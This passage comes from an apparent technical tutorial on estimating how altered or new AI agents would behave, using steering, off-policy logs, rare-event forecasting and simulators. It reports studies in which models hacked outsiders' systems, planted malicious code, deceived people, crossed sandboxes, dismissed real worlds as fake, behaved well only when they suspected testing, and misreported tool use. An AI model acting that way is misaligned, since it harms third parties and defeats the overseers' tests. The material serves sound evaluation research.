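The first tests ran in simulation, with ten household tasks and ten runs per task for each setting. Activating the "fast" group made the robot's gripper move on average 28% further than activating the "slow" group, although the size of the effect varied greatly between settings. Both conditions involved steering, so the comparison doesn't show that "fast" steering made the robot faster than normal.

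The researchers then tested a physical arm trained on a small number of demonstrations. In one task, the arm put a toy penguin in a basket, with ten runs for each version of the model. "Low" steering produced the lowest paths, while "high" steering and steering with randomly chosen vectors looked much like no steering. Adding the descriptive word to the instruction had a weaker effect than steering. These runs are evidence about real movements, and the risk was very low because the worst likely outcome was dropping the toy.

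In the other test, the arm put a toy seal on a plate. To measure speed, the researchers calculated the movement each version of the model proposed at each step, but the arm carried out only the unsteered version's. "Slow" steering produced the smallest proposed movements, while "fast" steering again resembled no steering. Every version saw the same camera images, so the comparison was fair, and the arm would not have carried out a dangerous movement proposed by a steered version.

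But this design can support only a claim about the model's next action. If the arm had moved slowly, the next image would have been different, and the model might have corrected itself or stalled. Häon and colleagues warn that a group of vectors can mix "slow and careful" with "slow and stuck". We can't tell these two apart from a record of the movements proposed along the unsteered path, although the difference would be obvious to anyone watching the arm.

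### Real outcomes

The ablation's effect on data loss also depends on the company's backups and on how quickly employees notice a missing file, so only evidence from the real company can establish it. But the researchers may never need that evidence, because the ablation is meant to find the cause of the deletions, and the company is unlikely to use an agent with part of its internals removed. If the ablation suggests that the backup signal is the cause, the repair might be a rule that the server confirms a backup before any deletion. The company then needs live evidence about that rule, which is much safer to try on a real server than an altered model.

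### States the model never enters

In ordinary use, a model's activations occupy only a small part of the space of possible values, and steering or ablation can push them outside that part. Suppose that h·d, the strength of the backup signal, is about 7 in recordings where a backup exists and about 3 where none does. Ablation sets it to 0, a value that appears in no recording, and the later layers may not process it as "no backup". If the deletion rate then falls from 80% to 30%, the signal may have been causing the deletions, or the unusual value may have disrupted the model in a way that happens to reduce deletions.

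A milder edit sets the signal to its usual value without a backup:

h′ = h − (h·d)d + 3d

This keeps the number in its normal range, but the directory listing in the model's context still shows a backup folder, so the combination can be abnormal. Patching in activations from a real run without a backup has the same weakness, because the patched values are natural but may contradict the model's other activations and its context.

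Natural activations are still useful for checking results obtained with artificial ones. Chen and colleagues replaced the activations at the verdict with those from a matching scenario, kept the written verdict fixed, and found no detectable effect on the action in any of the three models. Steering had given the same result, so the weak link between verdict and action was probably not an artifact of using unnatural activations.

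In the study of permissions, by contrast, the trained vector changed none of the eligibility answers. The researchers then replaced about 95% of the model's stored record of the conversation with data from a run in which the new condition had applied from the start. After this swap, all 256 answers in the cases about permissions followed the new condition, but so much had been replaced that the result gives little evidence about which part was responsible. Making an edit more natural often requires changing more of the model, which makes the cause harder to locate.

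The disk researchers can also check whether the ablation has disrupted the agent's behavior in general. If the probability lost by "delete the folder" goes to "list the largest files" or "ask the user", the ablated agent is still behaving sensibly. If it goes to malformed commands, the drop is only weak evidence about the backup signal. Varying the strength of the edit also helps, because an effect that grows steadily from small edits is more credible than one that appears only when the model breaks down.

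Unnatural states also make an altered agent riskier to run live, because everything developers know about its behaviour from testing or use comes from states it normally enters. When Okcu and colleagues skipped part of a layer, the worst result was a wrong turn in a text maze. On a company server, a similar disruption could make the agent issue any command its permissions allow.

### Forecasting the side effects of steering

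It would help researchers to be able to predict what else an intervention will change. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) began by measuring how common these side effects are. They steered three language models towards one behaviour at a time, such as being concise or showing initiative, and had another model score the responses for 67 behaviours on a four-point scale. Very strong steering ruined the text, so they first found the range of strengths that left it intact for each steering direction.

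Steering one behaviour significantly changed about 22 to 33 others, depending on the model. The typical change was 0.20 to 0.25 points, compared with about 0.007 for random directions. The effect of one behaviour on another often differed from the effect in reverse. Steering one model towards thoroughness made it disclose its uncertainty more often, but steering it towards disclosing uncertainty made it less thorough.

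Two dissimilar steering directions can still interfere with each other, although people commonly assume they won't. A's similarity to B is the same as B's similarity to A, so it can't predict when steering along A will affect B in the opposite way to how steering along B affects A. Measures of similarity explained at most 23% of the variation in side effects. A direction's similarity to the one for refusing harmful requests also didn't predict whether steering along it would change refusals.

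The forecasting method uses only ordinary, unsteered responses. From these, Ong and colleagues learned a linear map P that predicts a later layer's activations from those of an earlier one, and a probe r for each behaviour at the later layer. If d is the steering direction, the forecast is

predicted side effect = r · (Pd)

The map carries the push forward through the model, and the probe measures how far the result points towards the behaviour. A positive number predicts more of that behaviour and a negative number less. The method needed about 1,300 to 2,000 ordinary responses per model, while measuring the side effects directly took about 128,000 steered ones.

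For the tenth of side effects it ranked highest, the method predicted the direction correctly in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. Replacing the map's prediction with the actual shift in activations, which requires steering the model, improved the forecasts only modestly and in some cases not at all. So when steering is weak enough to leave the text intact, a map learned from normal states predicts its effect on activations fairly well. This is mild evidence that moderate steering does not always push the model into entirely unfamiliar states.

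The forecasts do not give the size of a side effect in usable units. They also cover only written behaviour, and nobody has shown that the method works for tool calls or robot movements. For the disk agent, researchers might get a similar forecast that weakening the backup signal would also make the agent less likely to ask before it acts, and they could test that offline first. But 22% to 32% of the highest-ranked predictions had the wrong direction, which is too many to justify giving the altered agent access to a live server.

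## Estimating from logs what a changed agent would have done

Offline tests of a model's internals don't show how the world responds to its actions. A company that has used its office agent for a year has logs of what the server and the employees did after each action. Off-policy evaluation uses such logs to estimate how a changed agent would perform, without running it. A policy is an agent's rule for choosing actions, and "off-policy" means that the data come from a different policy than the one under study. Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, mention robotics, marketing and medicine as fields where trying out a new policy can be costly, risky or unethical.

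### Reweighting the logged runs

The changed agent would produce some of the logged runs more often than the old agent did, and others less often. Importance sampling corrects for this by giving each run a weight. Suppose the logs contain n runs, and Yᵢ is the outcome of run i, say 1 if the company lost data and 0 if it didn't. The estimated rate of data loss for the changed agent is

estimate = (1/n) × ∑ᵢ wᵢYᵢ, with wᵢ = ∏ₜ [ π′(aₜ | hₜ) / π(aₜ | hₜ) ]

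where π and π′ are the old and the changed agent's probabilities of the logged action, given the history at that step. If the changed agent is twice as likely to make the choices in a run, that run counts double. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Autoregressive Diffusion World Models for Off-Policy Evaluation of LLM Agents*, point out that the world's factor is the same for both agents and cancels. Researchers therefore need no model of the server, because the logged responses came from the real one.

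The estimate is right on average if the world still responds as it did when the company collected the logs and three other conditions hold.

Researchers need the probability the old agent gave each logged action. With open model weights, they can recompute it exactly if they kept the full context, the model version and the sampling settings. Otherwise they have to estimate it, which is difficult for long replies. *OTROPE* (2026) proposes a method that avoids these probabilities, because for long outputs they become extremely small and their ratios become unstable.

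The actions and outcomes must also have no hidden common causes. An agent whose choices depend only on its recorded context and random sampling meets this condition. But suppose an employee reviewed every deletion the agent proposed and approved only those where she knew of a backup. If the log lists only the approved deletions, deletions will look safer than they would be without review.

The last condition is overlap. The old agent must have had some chance of taking every action the changed agent might take in the same situation.

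### Why long runs defeat the method

Suppose that at every step the logged agent lists the largest files half the time and deletes a folder the other half. The changed agent lists files 75% of the time and deletes a folder 25% of the time. Each logged listing then gets a weight of 0.75/0.5 = 1.5, and each logged deletion gets a weight of 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. The average weight is 1, as it should be, but the average squared weight is (1.5² + 0.5²)/2 = 1.25.

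As a rule of thumb, n weighted runs from the logs are as informative as n/m runs of the changed agent itself, where m is the mean squared weight. Here m is 1.25 for a single step, and because weights multiply from step to step, it is 1.25ᵀ for a run of T steps.

| Steps per run | Mean squared weight | What 100,000 logged runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.25 | 80,000 runs |
| 5 | 3.05 | about 33,000 runs |
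| 10 | 9.3 | about 10,700 runs |
| 20 | 87 | about 1,150 runs |
| 50 | about 70,000 | one or two runs |

In a typical 50-step run, the old agent lists files about 25 times, which gives the run a weight below 0.001. The weights average 1 only because of rare runs in which it lists files far more often. More than 60% of the mean squared weight comes from runs with at least 45 listings, which the old agent produces about twice in a billion runs.

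A log of 100,000 runs will almost certainly contain none of these rare runs, so its weights make the estimate look more reliable than it is. If researchers used the observed weights to calculate how many runs the log is worth, they would typically get several dozen instead of one or two. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) also warns that observed weights cannot guarantee that the samples cover paths nobody has seen.

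Weighting each intermediate result only by the choices that came before it does not always reduce the variance, as Liu, Bacon and Brunskill (2019) found in *Understanding the Curse of Horizon in Off-Policy Evaluation via Conditional Importance Sampling*. Researchers can gain more by asking only what would happen if the changed agent made one particular decision and the old agent made all the others. The weight then contains a single ratio, and the 100,000 runs have an effective sample size of 80,000, however long each run lasts.

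### What better estimators and bounds can recover

A doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a model that predicts outcomes. For a single decision, each logged run contributes

V̂(h) + w × (Y − Q̂(h, a))

where Q̂(h, a) is the predicted outcome of the logged action and V̂(h) is the average prediction over the actions the changed agent might take. Suppose the model predicts a 10% chance of data loss after a deletion and none after a listing, but the true chance after a deletion is 20%. The changed agent deletes 25% of the time, so the prediction alone gives 2.5%. Half of the logged runs contain a deletion. Their losses exceed the prediction by 10 points on average and their weight is 0.5, which adds 0.5 × 0.5 × 10 = 2.5 points. The estimate is 5%, the correct answer.

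The method is called doubly robust because, with enough data, its estimate is correct if either the action probabilities or the predictions are correct. When the probabilities are known exactly, the benefit is lower variance, because the weights multiply only the prediction errors. Jiang and Li extended the method to many steps and tested it on a simulated car that has to climb a hill in 100 steps. With 5,000 logged runs, it was more accurate than importance sampling in all four comparisons.

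Jiang and Li also prove a limit on how precise any unbiased estimator can be when evaluators assume nothing about the world beyond the recorded history. Even if they predict average outcomes perfectly, the estimate's variance still includes the variance of the world's response at each step, multiplied by the squared weights up to that point. In the example above, if responses are equally unpredictable in every run, the variance of the response to the fiftieth action is multiplied by about 70,000. The limit matters less when the server's responses are nearly predictable.

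Liu, Xiong and colleagues avoid the weights by learning a simulator from the logs and running the new agent in it. They report that this method ranks agents accurately on several benchmarks. However, errors in the simulator can carry over from one step to the next, and a correct ranking doesn't measure how often the best agent would cause harm.

A standard inequality gives a weighted estimate a guaranteed margin of error of b√(ln(2/δ)/(2n)) with confidence 1 − δ, where b is the range of the weighted outcomes and n is the number of runs. For 100,000 five-step runs and 95% confidence, the margin is 3.3 percentage points. For the same number of 50-step runs, the largest possible weight is about 640 million and the margin is about 2.7 million, which is uninformative for a rate between 0 and 1. Jiang and Li note that practitioners usually replace these margins with approximations, which are narrower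 but can fail when the sample is missing a few enormous weights.

### Actions the old agent never took

Suppose that ablating the backup signal leads the agent to compress the project folders in 20% of its runs. The original agent never did this, so the logs contain no information about what happens next. Importance sampling adds nothing for the missing runs, as if all of them had ended well, and it doesn't produce an error message.

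If the other 80% of runs contribute 3 percentage points of data loss, the estimate is 3%. The true rate could be anywhere from 3%, if compressing never loses data, to 23%, if it always does. Researchers should report the whole range unless they know more, for example that the compression program checks its output before removing the originals. A doubly robust estimator would give a single figure, but for the compressed folders it would rely entirely on extrapolation by the prediction model.

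In short runs, researchers can detect the gap because the average weight is near 0.8 instead of 1. This check is less useful in long runs, where the average often falls below 1 just because the logs are missing the runs with the largest weights. If the model is open-weight, researchers can check more directly by giving the ablated model the recorded histories and calculating how likely it is to do something absent from the logs. They then know how often the agent would compress the folders, but still not how the server would respond.

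Language models can also satisfy the overlap condition in theory but fail it in practice. With ordinary random sampling, a model gives a tiny probability to almost any command, but a command with a one-in-a-billion chance won't appear in a realistic log. If developers set the model to always choose its most likely output, the logs contain no alternatives.

This weakness matters most when researchers ablate a component that restrains the agent, because the altered agent then does things the original did not, and logs are most informative about changes that barely affect what the agent does.

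### Forecasting rare actions from safe samples

An unaltered agent can also do something that appears nowhere in its logs. If the office agent deletes files unasked once in a million requests, a thousand tests will almost certainly miss it. At a company that handles ten million requests, it would happen about ten times. Researchers can study such rare actions offline, as they can any claim about an agent's next action, but they need very many samples.

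A query can have a small chance of producing harmful output even when every sampled answer is safe. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call this chance, p, the query's elicitation probability. They convert p to a score, −log(−log p), fit a straight line relating the ten highest scores to the logarithm of how rare such queries are, and extend the line to larger numbers of queries.

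For example, suppose the riskiest query in a hundred has a probability of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in a thousand has 10⁻⁴. The exponent shrinks by a third with each tenfold increase in queries, so the forecast is about 0.2% for the riskiest query in 10,000 and 1.7% for the riskiest in 100,000.

Jones and colleagues mostly measured the probability that a model would output a specific text containing instructions for a dangerous substance. They used 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. Forecasts from a simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, were too low 72% of the time.

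In a test closer to an agent's choices, Claude 3.5 Sonnet answered multiple-choice questions under many different standing instructions. One option in each question involved seeking power, avoiding shutdown or copying itself elsewhere. Forecasts of the highest probability that any instruction would give this option were off by 0.05 on average. The average error rose to 0.14 for questions where no instruction in the smaller sample had pushed the probability above one half, which is when developers most need a forecast. A model's answers to multiple-choice questions may also differ from what it does with real tools.

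The forecasts assume that later queries resemble the earlier ones, but small differences can matter a lot. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) had another model reword harmful requests without trying to make them more effective. For one request, the estimated chance of a harmful answer from Llama-3.1-8B was 1.4 in ten million, but the worst of 25 rewordings raised it to 1.4 in a thousand. Estimates from 30% of the reworded requests predicted the worst cases among the other 70% well, though both groups came from the same pool.

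### Making the rare action common

Angell and colleagues also reduced the number of samples needed. They steered a model's activations to make harmful answers more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and used importance sampling to estimate how often the original would give the same answers. The method matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. About 500 samples were enough to estimate probabilities around one in ten thousand.

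Yang and colleagues trained a copy of the model to produce a rare event more often, with a penalty for drifting too far from the original. They tested the method on events whose true probabilities they could establish separately, down to one in a billion. For events rarer than one in ten million on GPT-2 Small, an early language model, 95% of estimates came within a factor of about 16 of the truth, averaged over events. Each estimate used only 128 samples after training. But most of the events were the appearance of a particular token in at most 50 tokens of text, which is much simpler than an agent's harmful plan.

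Examples of a rare event can be too hard to find, so Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tried to estimate the probability of such events from a model's internals. The event was a small model outputting a given token on a random input, with true rates between one in a billion and one in 100,000. They recorded the model's activations on ordinary inputs, split each recording into two uncorrelated parts, and recombined parts from different inputs. This turns n recordings into n² artificial ones, some of which may produce the token even if no real input did.

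This method was better than ordinary sampling but less accurate than importance sampling, which searched for inputs that triggered the token. However, before scoring the estimates, Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would know in practice. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, repeated the comparison without this adjustment. Importance sampling often returned exactly zero for the rarest tokens, while the recombined activations gave estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but the recombined activations scored better when the scoring penalised missed risks heavily, as it usually should for irreversible actions.

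Both studies used models with one to four layers. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes the field as "still in its infancy".

Newer work covers commercial models, but the estimated probability of a behaviour still depends on which inputs researchers count. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 give excessively long answers, without access to the models' internals. They warn that their figures apply to an artificial set of prompts and do not show how common the behaviour is in deployment. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Carroll (2026) reports that simulated deployment gave informative forecasts of misbehaviour in real use, but Eshra and colleagues note that this approach loses precision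 when events are rare enough.

Grading errors also limit how low a rate can be measured. If a grader wrongly flags one harmless action in 10,000, an action that occurs once in a million will seem about a hundred times as common as it is. People need to check the flagged cases before anyone trusts the estimate.

An agent may take several steps to cause a rare harm, such as finding a password, using it and then deleting a database. Angell and colleagues outline an extension to multi-turn conversations that multiplies the probability ratios across turns and simulates the user's replies. Applying this method to an office agent would also require a simulated server, and the weights would again become less reliable with every step.

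## Whether results from a simulated world hold in the real one

Researchers use a simulated world when neither logs nor replays can show how the real world would respond to an agent's actions. If the ablated office agent loses data in 5% of simulated runs, would it also lose data in about 5% of real ones?

Results from a simulated world may not hold in the real one, for two reasons. The simulator may respond wrongly, for example by confirming a deletion that the real server would have rejected. The agent may also act differently because it recognizes the simulation. In the formula for a rollout, a simulator replaces the world factor W with an imitation. The agent factor π is still the same function, but the histories it receives may now contain signs of a simulation, such as a colleague who answers every email within a second. Fixing one problem does not fix the other, since a perfect copy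 of the file server would not remove those signs, and an agent that never recognizes the simulation can still get wrong responses from it.

Testers sometimes accept unrealistic responses on purpose. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of fraud and data leaks that government institutes from several countries ran together. The testers used only synthetic tools, which made the tests less realistic but avoided unplanned effects on real people. They also wrote by hand some tools that a language model had previously simulated, because the model's replies varied from run to run and would have made it harder to compare results across languages.

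### Anthropic's simulated replications

After its cyber incidents, Anthropic simulated their circumstances using a capture-the-flag task that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. It ran each model 150 times and counted the runs with at least one severely harmful action, such as breaking into an outsider's system, planting malicious code or deceiving a person. Mythos 5 took such an action in 82% of runs, Opus 5 in 31% and Mythos 5.1 in 33%. The gap between Mythos 5 and the newer models is about ten times its standard error, but the two-point gap between the newer models could easily be chance.

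In every harmful run, the model had described all or part of its environment as fake. Mythos 5 treated the whole environment as simulated in 76% of its harmful runs. In the other 24%, it accepted the computers as real but dismissed the people as bots or actors. Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 acted harmfully only after correctly stating that the world was simulated.

For the newer models, the measured rate of harm is therefore a product:

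P(harm) = P(S) × P(harm | S)

where S means that the model states that the world is simulated. Both factors were lower than for Mythos 5. But P(S) depends on the evidence in front of the model, and the evidence in a simulation differs from the evidence in the real world.

If models do harm more often when they think the world is simulated, the measured rate of harm could be too high. Suppose a model calls the world simulated in 62% of runs and does harm in half of those runs and in no others, which gives a rate of 31%. If real websites and real people reduced that 62% to 5%, the rate would be 2.5%. Anthropic points out that a language model wrote the human messages in its simulation and that they may have read that way, which would make the models' conclusion justified and less worrying.

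The measured rate could also be too low. A model that suspects a test may behave well because it expects someone to check, and its good behaviour then shows little about what it would do unobserved. P(S) is also not necessarily small in the real world. Mythos 5 called the live internet a simulation for most of its original run. Anthropic suggests that training may contribute, because models spend much of it in simulated environments and may assume they are in one whenever they are unsure. In about 0.025% of Mythos 5's training episodes, the model excused reckless or dishonest behaviour on the grounds that a website or program was fake.

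The lack of harm in the remaining runs is only moderately reassuring. If a model did no harm in 75 runs in which it never called the world simulated, its true rate of harm in such runs could still be as high as 4%. Anthropic's replays of Mythos 5 also showed that what a model says does not always reflect what it has concluded.

Results also varied between scenarios. When Anthropic gave the models ordinary programming tasks that they couldn't complete without crossing a sandbox boundary, Opus 5 tried to cross it in 15% of runs and Mythos 5.1 in none, although their rates had been almost equal in the capture-the-flag scenario. In a simplified version of the Hugging Face attack, none of the eight production models attacked. A variant that Anthropic had trained to cheat on tasks attacked in 38% of runs, which shows that the scenario could produce an attack.

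Researchers can measure part of the effect of a model suspecting it is in a simulation by randomly varying how real the simulation looks. If the model causes less harm when the simulation looks more real, the original rate of harm was probably too high for the real world. If it causes more harm, the model had been behaving well because it thought it was being tested.

### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's judgment, correct or not, that someone is testing it. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) cites earlier work in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 recognised tests of its values and often understood their precise purpose. It also shows that probes on Llama 3.3 70B's activations can separate test prompts from ordinary ones. The probes classified existing safety tests as tests too, so these probably look artificial to the model. *Evaluation Awareness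 Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) applied probes to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters and found that the signal of evaluation awareness grew with model size.

Models rarely mention that they are aware of being tested. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) calculated a direction in the activations of each of six open models. They used 16 pairs of prompts, in which one prompt told the model it was talking to a real user and the other told it that it was talking to an AI evaluator. In each model's best layer, this direction ranked a random test prompt as more test-like than a random ordinary one more than 70% of the time. Another model read 3,000 replies from each model to test questions about honesty, and found no sign of awareness in at least 93.9% of them.

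The two measures were also only weakly correlated across individual prompts. The correlation never exceeded 0.19, roughly what a random direction produced. Searching a transcript for remarks such as "this looks like a test" is therefore a poor way to decide which runs to trust. But the probe may partly detect exam-style wording, because the ordinary prompts came from real chats and the test prompts from published benchmarks.

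If a model's awareness of being tested distorts the results, researchers might be able to switch it off by steering. When Heidari and colleagues steered four models towards "evaluator", the average awareness score of the replies rose by 0.2 to 1.5 points on a scale from 0 to 3. Steering towards "real user" did not reliably lower the score, but the unsteered scores were already close to zero, so it is unclear whether the steering suppressed the awareness itself.

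A better test would measure what the agent does. Suppose the office agent deletes folders in 40% of simulated runs, but in 15% when researchers steer it towards "real user". The steering may have reduced deletions by removing the agent's suspicion that the folders were fake, or by making it more cautious, since Ong and colleagues found that steering one behaviour typically changes more than twenty others. The researchers could check by applying the same steering in replays of genuine office sessions that the agent already treats as real. If deletions fall there too, removing suspicion is not the explanation.

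### Forecasts compared with behaviour after release

Another approach is to build the test from real use, so that it contains few clues that it is a test. Carroll and ten colleagues at OpenAI took users' conversations with an earlier model, cut each one after a user's message and let an unreleased model write the next reply. Automatic graders counted 20 kinds of misbehaviour in the replies. After the release, the same graders counted them in real conversations with the new model, so the researchers could compare the forecast directly with the outcome.

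These conversations looked much more like ordinary use than standard tests did. The researchers asked GPT-5.2 to classify complete transcripts as real use or tests. They also counted how often the tested model reasoned about how it was being overseen or scored.

| Source of the transcripts | Classified as a test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.4% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.1% | 0.08% |
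| Standard tests, depending on the test | 98.9% to 100% | 0.8% to 76% |

The simulation's forecasts were informative but not precise. For kinds of forbidden content whose frequency changed by at least half, they predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of 13 cases, while tests made of deliberately difficult prompts got 7 right. For GPT-5.4, however, the simulation was closer to the truth than an assumption of no change from the previous model on only 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour, although it did better on those whose frequency changed substantially.

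The forecast was furthest off for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The predicted rate was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The researchers traced their largest errors mainly to differences between the test environment and the live product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

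These forecasts concern single replies, so they are mostly next-action claims. Forecasting an agent that makes hundreds of tool calls also requires a simulated world. For this harder case, the researchers took about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had worked with a coding agent, and had a language model imitate the tools. They gave this model the original session, a copy of the code from that time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to some network services. Another model then compared a real continuation with a simulated one and tried to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly the 50% expected from guessing, compared with 11.6% when the imitating model had none of these aids.

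That result helps more with the agent's suspicion that it is in a simulation than with wrong responses from the simulator. A simulated message that all tests passed may look genuine even if the real tests would have failed. To find such errors, researchers have to compare simulated outcomes with real ones, and roboticists have the most experience with this.

### Comparing a robot simulator with a robot

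Roboticists validate a simulator by running the same control policies in it and on a real robot. If the policies that do well in the simulator also do well on the robot, a new policy's simulated score is useful evidence of how it will perform in reality. *Evaluating Real-World Robot Manipulation Policies in Simulation* (Li, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) reports this comparison, based on about 1,500 trials, for SIMPLER, a set of simulated tasks such as picking up a can or opening a drawer.

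They first had to make the simulated arm move like the real one, so they replayed recorded commands and adjusted the stiffness and damping of the simulated joints until the two paths matched. Before this adjustment, the simulated arm missed the can. They also pasted photographs of the real background into the simulated images and matched the colours of the objects and the arm.

To compare the scores, they used the Pearson correlation r, which equals 1 when the simulated and real success rates lie on a rising straight line. They also introduced a measure of ranking errors. If Rᵢ is the real success rate of policy i, then

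MMRV = (1/N) ∑ᵢ maxⱼ |Rᵢ − Rⱼ| × 1[the simulator ranks i and j wrongly]

so each of the N policies contributes its most serious ranking error. Suppose three policies succeed in 80%, 50% and 45% of real trials. A simulator that swaps only the last two scores 0.033, because they hardly differ. One that reverses the whole order scores 0.333.

With six policies on three tasks, SIMPLER had an average r of 0.92 and an MMRV of 0.056. The researchers also ranked the policies by how closely their proposed movements matched recorded demonstrations, which requires no simulator. That method did worse, with an r of 0.31 and an MMRV of 0.375. The size of a policy's errors in single movements is apparently a poor predictor of whether the robot completes the task.

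SIMPLER also predicted the effects of some interventions. When the researchers changed the table to an unfamiliar plain colour, success fell by 2 points in simulation and 4 in reality. With an unfamiliar pattern, it fell by 24 points in simulation and 25 in reality. One policy, Octo-Base, never succeeded in simulation with the arm's original colouring but succeeded in 29.3% of trials with one adjusted version. The researchers then wrapped the real arm in gift paper, and Octo-Base was again more sensitive to the arm's appearance than another policy.

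Simulated success rates can be wrong even when they correlate highly with real ones. If policies succeed in 20%, 40% and 60% of real trials but in 10%, 20% and 30% of simulated ones, r is exactly 1, yet every simulated rate is half the real one. This error would not matter for SIMPLER's purpose, which was to find out which policy was better, but it would matter to someone who needs to know how often a robot will drop a glass.

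### Worlds generated as video

Building a physics simulator requires modeling every object's weight, shape and friction. A newer method trains a video generator, which roboticists call a world model, on recordings of robots to predict what the cameras will see after each movement. The policy acts on the predicted images, and the world model then generates the next ones.

*Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Choromanski, Devin and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) compares predictions from the company's Veo video generator, adapted to a two-armed robot, with more than 1,600 real trials. The comparison covered eight policies and five tasks. The generator ranked the policies accurately in familiar scenes but predicted lower success rates than the robot achieved. The researchers also tested the best policy after altering the background, adding distracting toys or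 asking for an unfamiliar object. Simulated and real success rates across these changes had a correlation of 0.86, but this was calculated from only a handful of conditions.

Generated video lets researchers look for accidents that nobody would want to stage. In one scene, the robot touched a person's hand while reaching for a red block. In another, it closed a laptop while scissors lay on the keyboard. The researchers then recreated both scenes with props, and the real robot behaved in the same unsafe way. Accidents in generated video can therefore suggest what to test carefully on a physical robot. A lack of accidents would be much weaker evidence of safety, because episodes lasted only eight seconds and small objects in contact were hard to simulate. In one case, a new object appeared while the gripper was handling another.

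Other world models make policies look better than they are. When a gripper closes beside an object, the generator shows it lifting the object anyway, perhaps because most of its training videos show successful grasps. *ProWorld* (Wang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reduced this error by adding failed attempts from a physics simulator to the training data. Across 12 combinations of policy and task, the correlation between predicted and real success rates rose only from 0.93 to 0.95. But according to the fitted lines, the predicted success rate for a policy that really succeeded 10% of the time fell from 26% to 19%. Two rival world models had correlations of 0.33 and 0.67 on the same comparison. *DreamTrue* (2026) reports similar invented successes and reduced the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, although it measured that error against a conventional simulator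 rather than real trials.

The most impressive correlation comes from an easier test. In *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026), six policies' success rates in a world model had a correlation of 0.983 with their real success rates over 540 evaluations. The model predicted the video from the starting image and the policy's sequence of actions, so the policy never had to react to generated images. This tests how the generated world responds to given actions, but not whether a policy would choose the same actions there.

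A world model can predict the right success rate but the wrong causes of failure, which matters a great deal in a causal experiment. *WorldFailBench* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot that grasps a cloth and drops it, while in the generated video it reaches for the basket. Both runs count as failures, but the first calls for a better grip and the second for better planning. On one set of simulated tasks, seven world models misjudged how often each kind of failure occurred by an average of 16 to 34 percentage points, depending on the model.

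Zhang and colleagues also made small changes to a scene, such as moving the basket, that sharply reduced success in the reference simulator. The world models showed a smaller drop in 95.2% of cases. An intervention's effect is a difference between two success rates, so a simulator that shrinks such differences could make an important cause look harmless.

The grader can also introduce errors. *RoboWorld* (2026) includes examples in which GPT-4o scored videos 4 or 5 out of 5 even though the scene hardly changed. Choromanski and colleagues used human graders, who avoid this problem but are slower.

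### Backtests and market impact

Developers usually test a trading program with a backtest, which runs the program on recorded prices and calculates what it would have earned. Those prices come from a market in which the program wasn't trading, so a simple backtest assumes that the program's orders would not have moved them. It therefore cannot measure how the market would have reacted to those orders.

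Suppose an agent wants to buy 1,000 shares, and sellers are offering 300 at €20.00, 400 at €20.05 and 300 at €20.10. A backtest that prices every share at the best offer puts the cost at €20,000, but the purchase would cost €20,050. Researchers can calculate this difference from a full record of the offers, but not how other traders would respond to the purchase. Some may withdraw their offers because they suspect that the buyer knows something, and others may see a chance to sell more.

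A common rule of thumb puts the price change caused by a large order at roughly

σ × √(Q/V)

where σ is the typical daily price movement, Q the size of the order and V the day's trading volume. If σ is 2% and the order is 1% of the volume, the price moves by about 0.2%. A strategy that earns 0.1% per trade in a backtest could lose money at that size.

The error grows when an intervention changes the size of the orders. Suppose steering makes the agent trade four times as much. A backtest would show four times the profit. But by the rule of thumb, the price change doubles and applies to four times as many shares, so moving the market costs eight times as much.

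Using a language model as the agent adds another problem. If the model's training data cover the period of the backtest, it may have memorized which companies did well, information it could never have in live trading.

Market simulators replace the recorded prices with artificial traders that can respond to the agent's orders. ABIDES, which Byrd, Hybinette and Balch introduced in 2019, simulates a stock exchange where such traders place orders. Researchers can run the same simulated market twice, with and without the agent's order, and attribute the difference in prices to the order. They can't make this comparison in a real market because nobody can repeat a trading day.

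Whether results from a simulated market hold in the real one depends on how the artificial traders behave. Developers usually adjust these traders until the simulated prices resemble real ones, for example in how often large jumps occur and how long turbulent periods last. But realistic prices don't guarantee a realistic reaction to a large order, because different groups of traders can produce similar price patterns and still react differently to the order.

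### Measuring the reaction with small bets

Researchers can measure a market's reaction directly by making small trades at random. Camerer (1998), in *Can Asset Markets Be Manipulated?*, did this at racetracks where all bets on a race go into a shared pool and the odds depend on how the money is divided. He picked two horses with similar odds in the same race, bet $500 or $1,000 on one, and cancelled the bet before the race began. The other horse served as the control.

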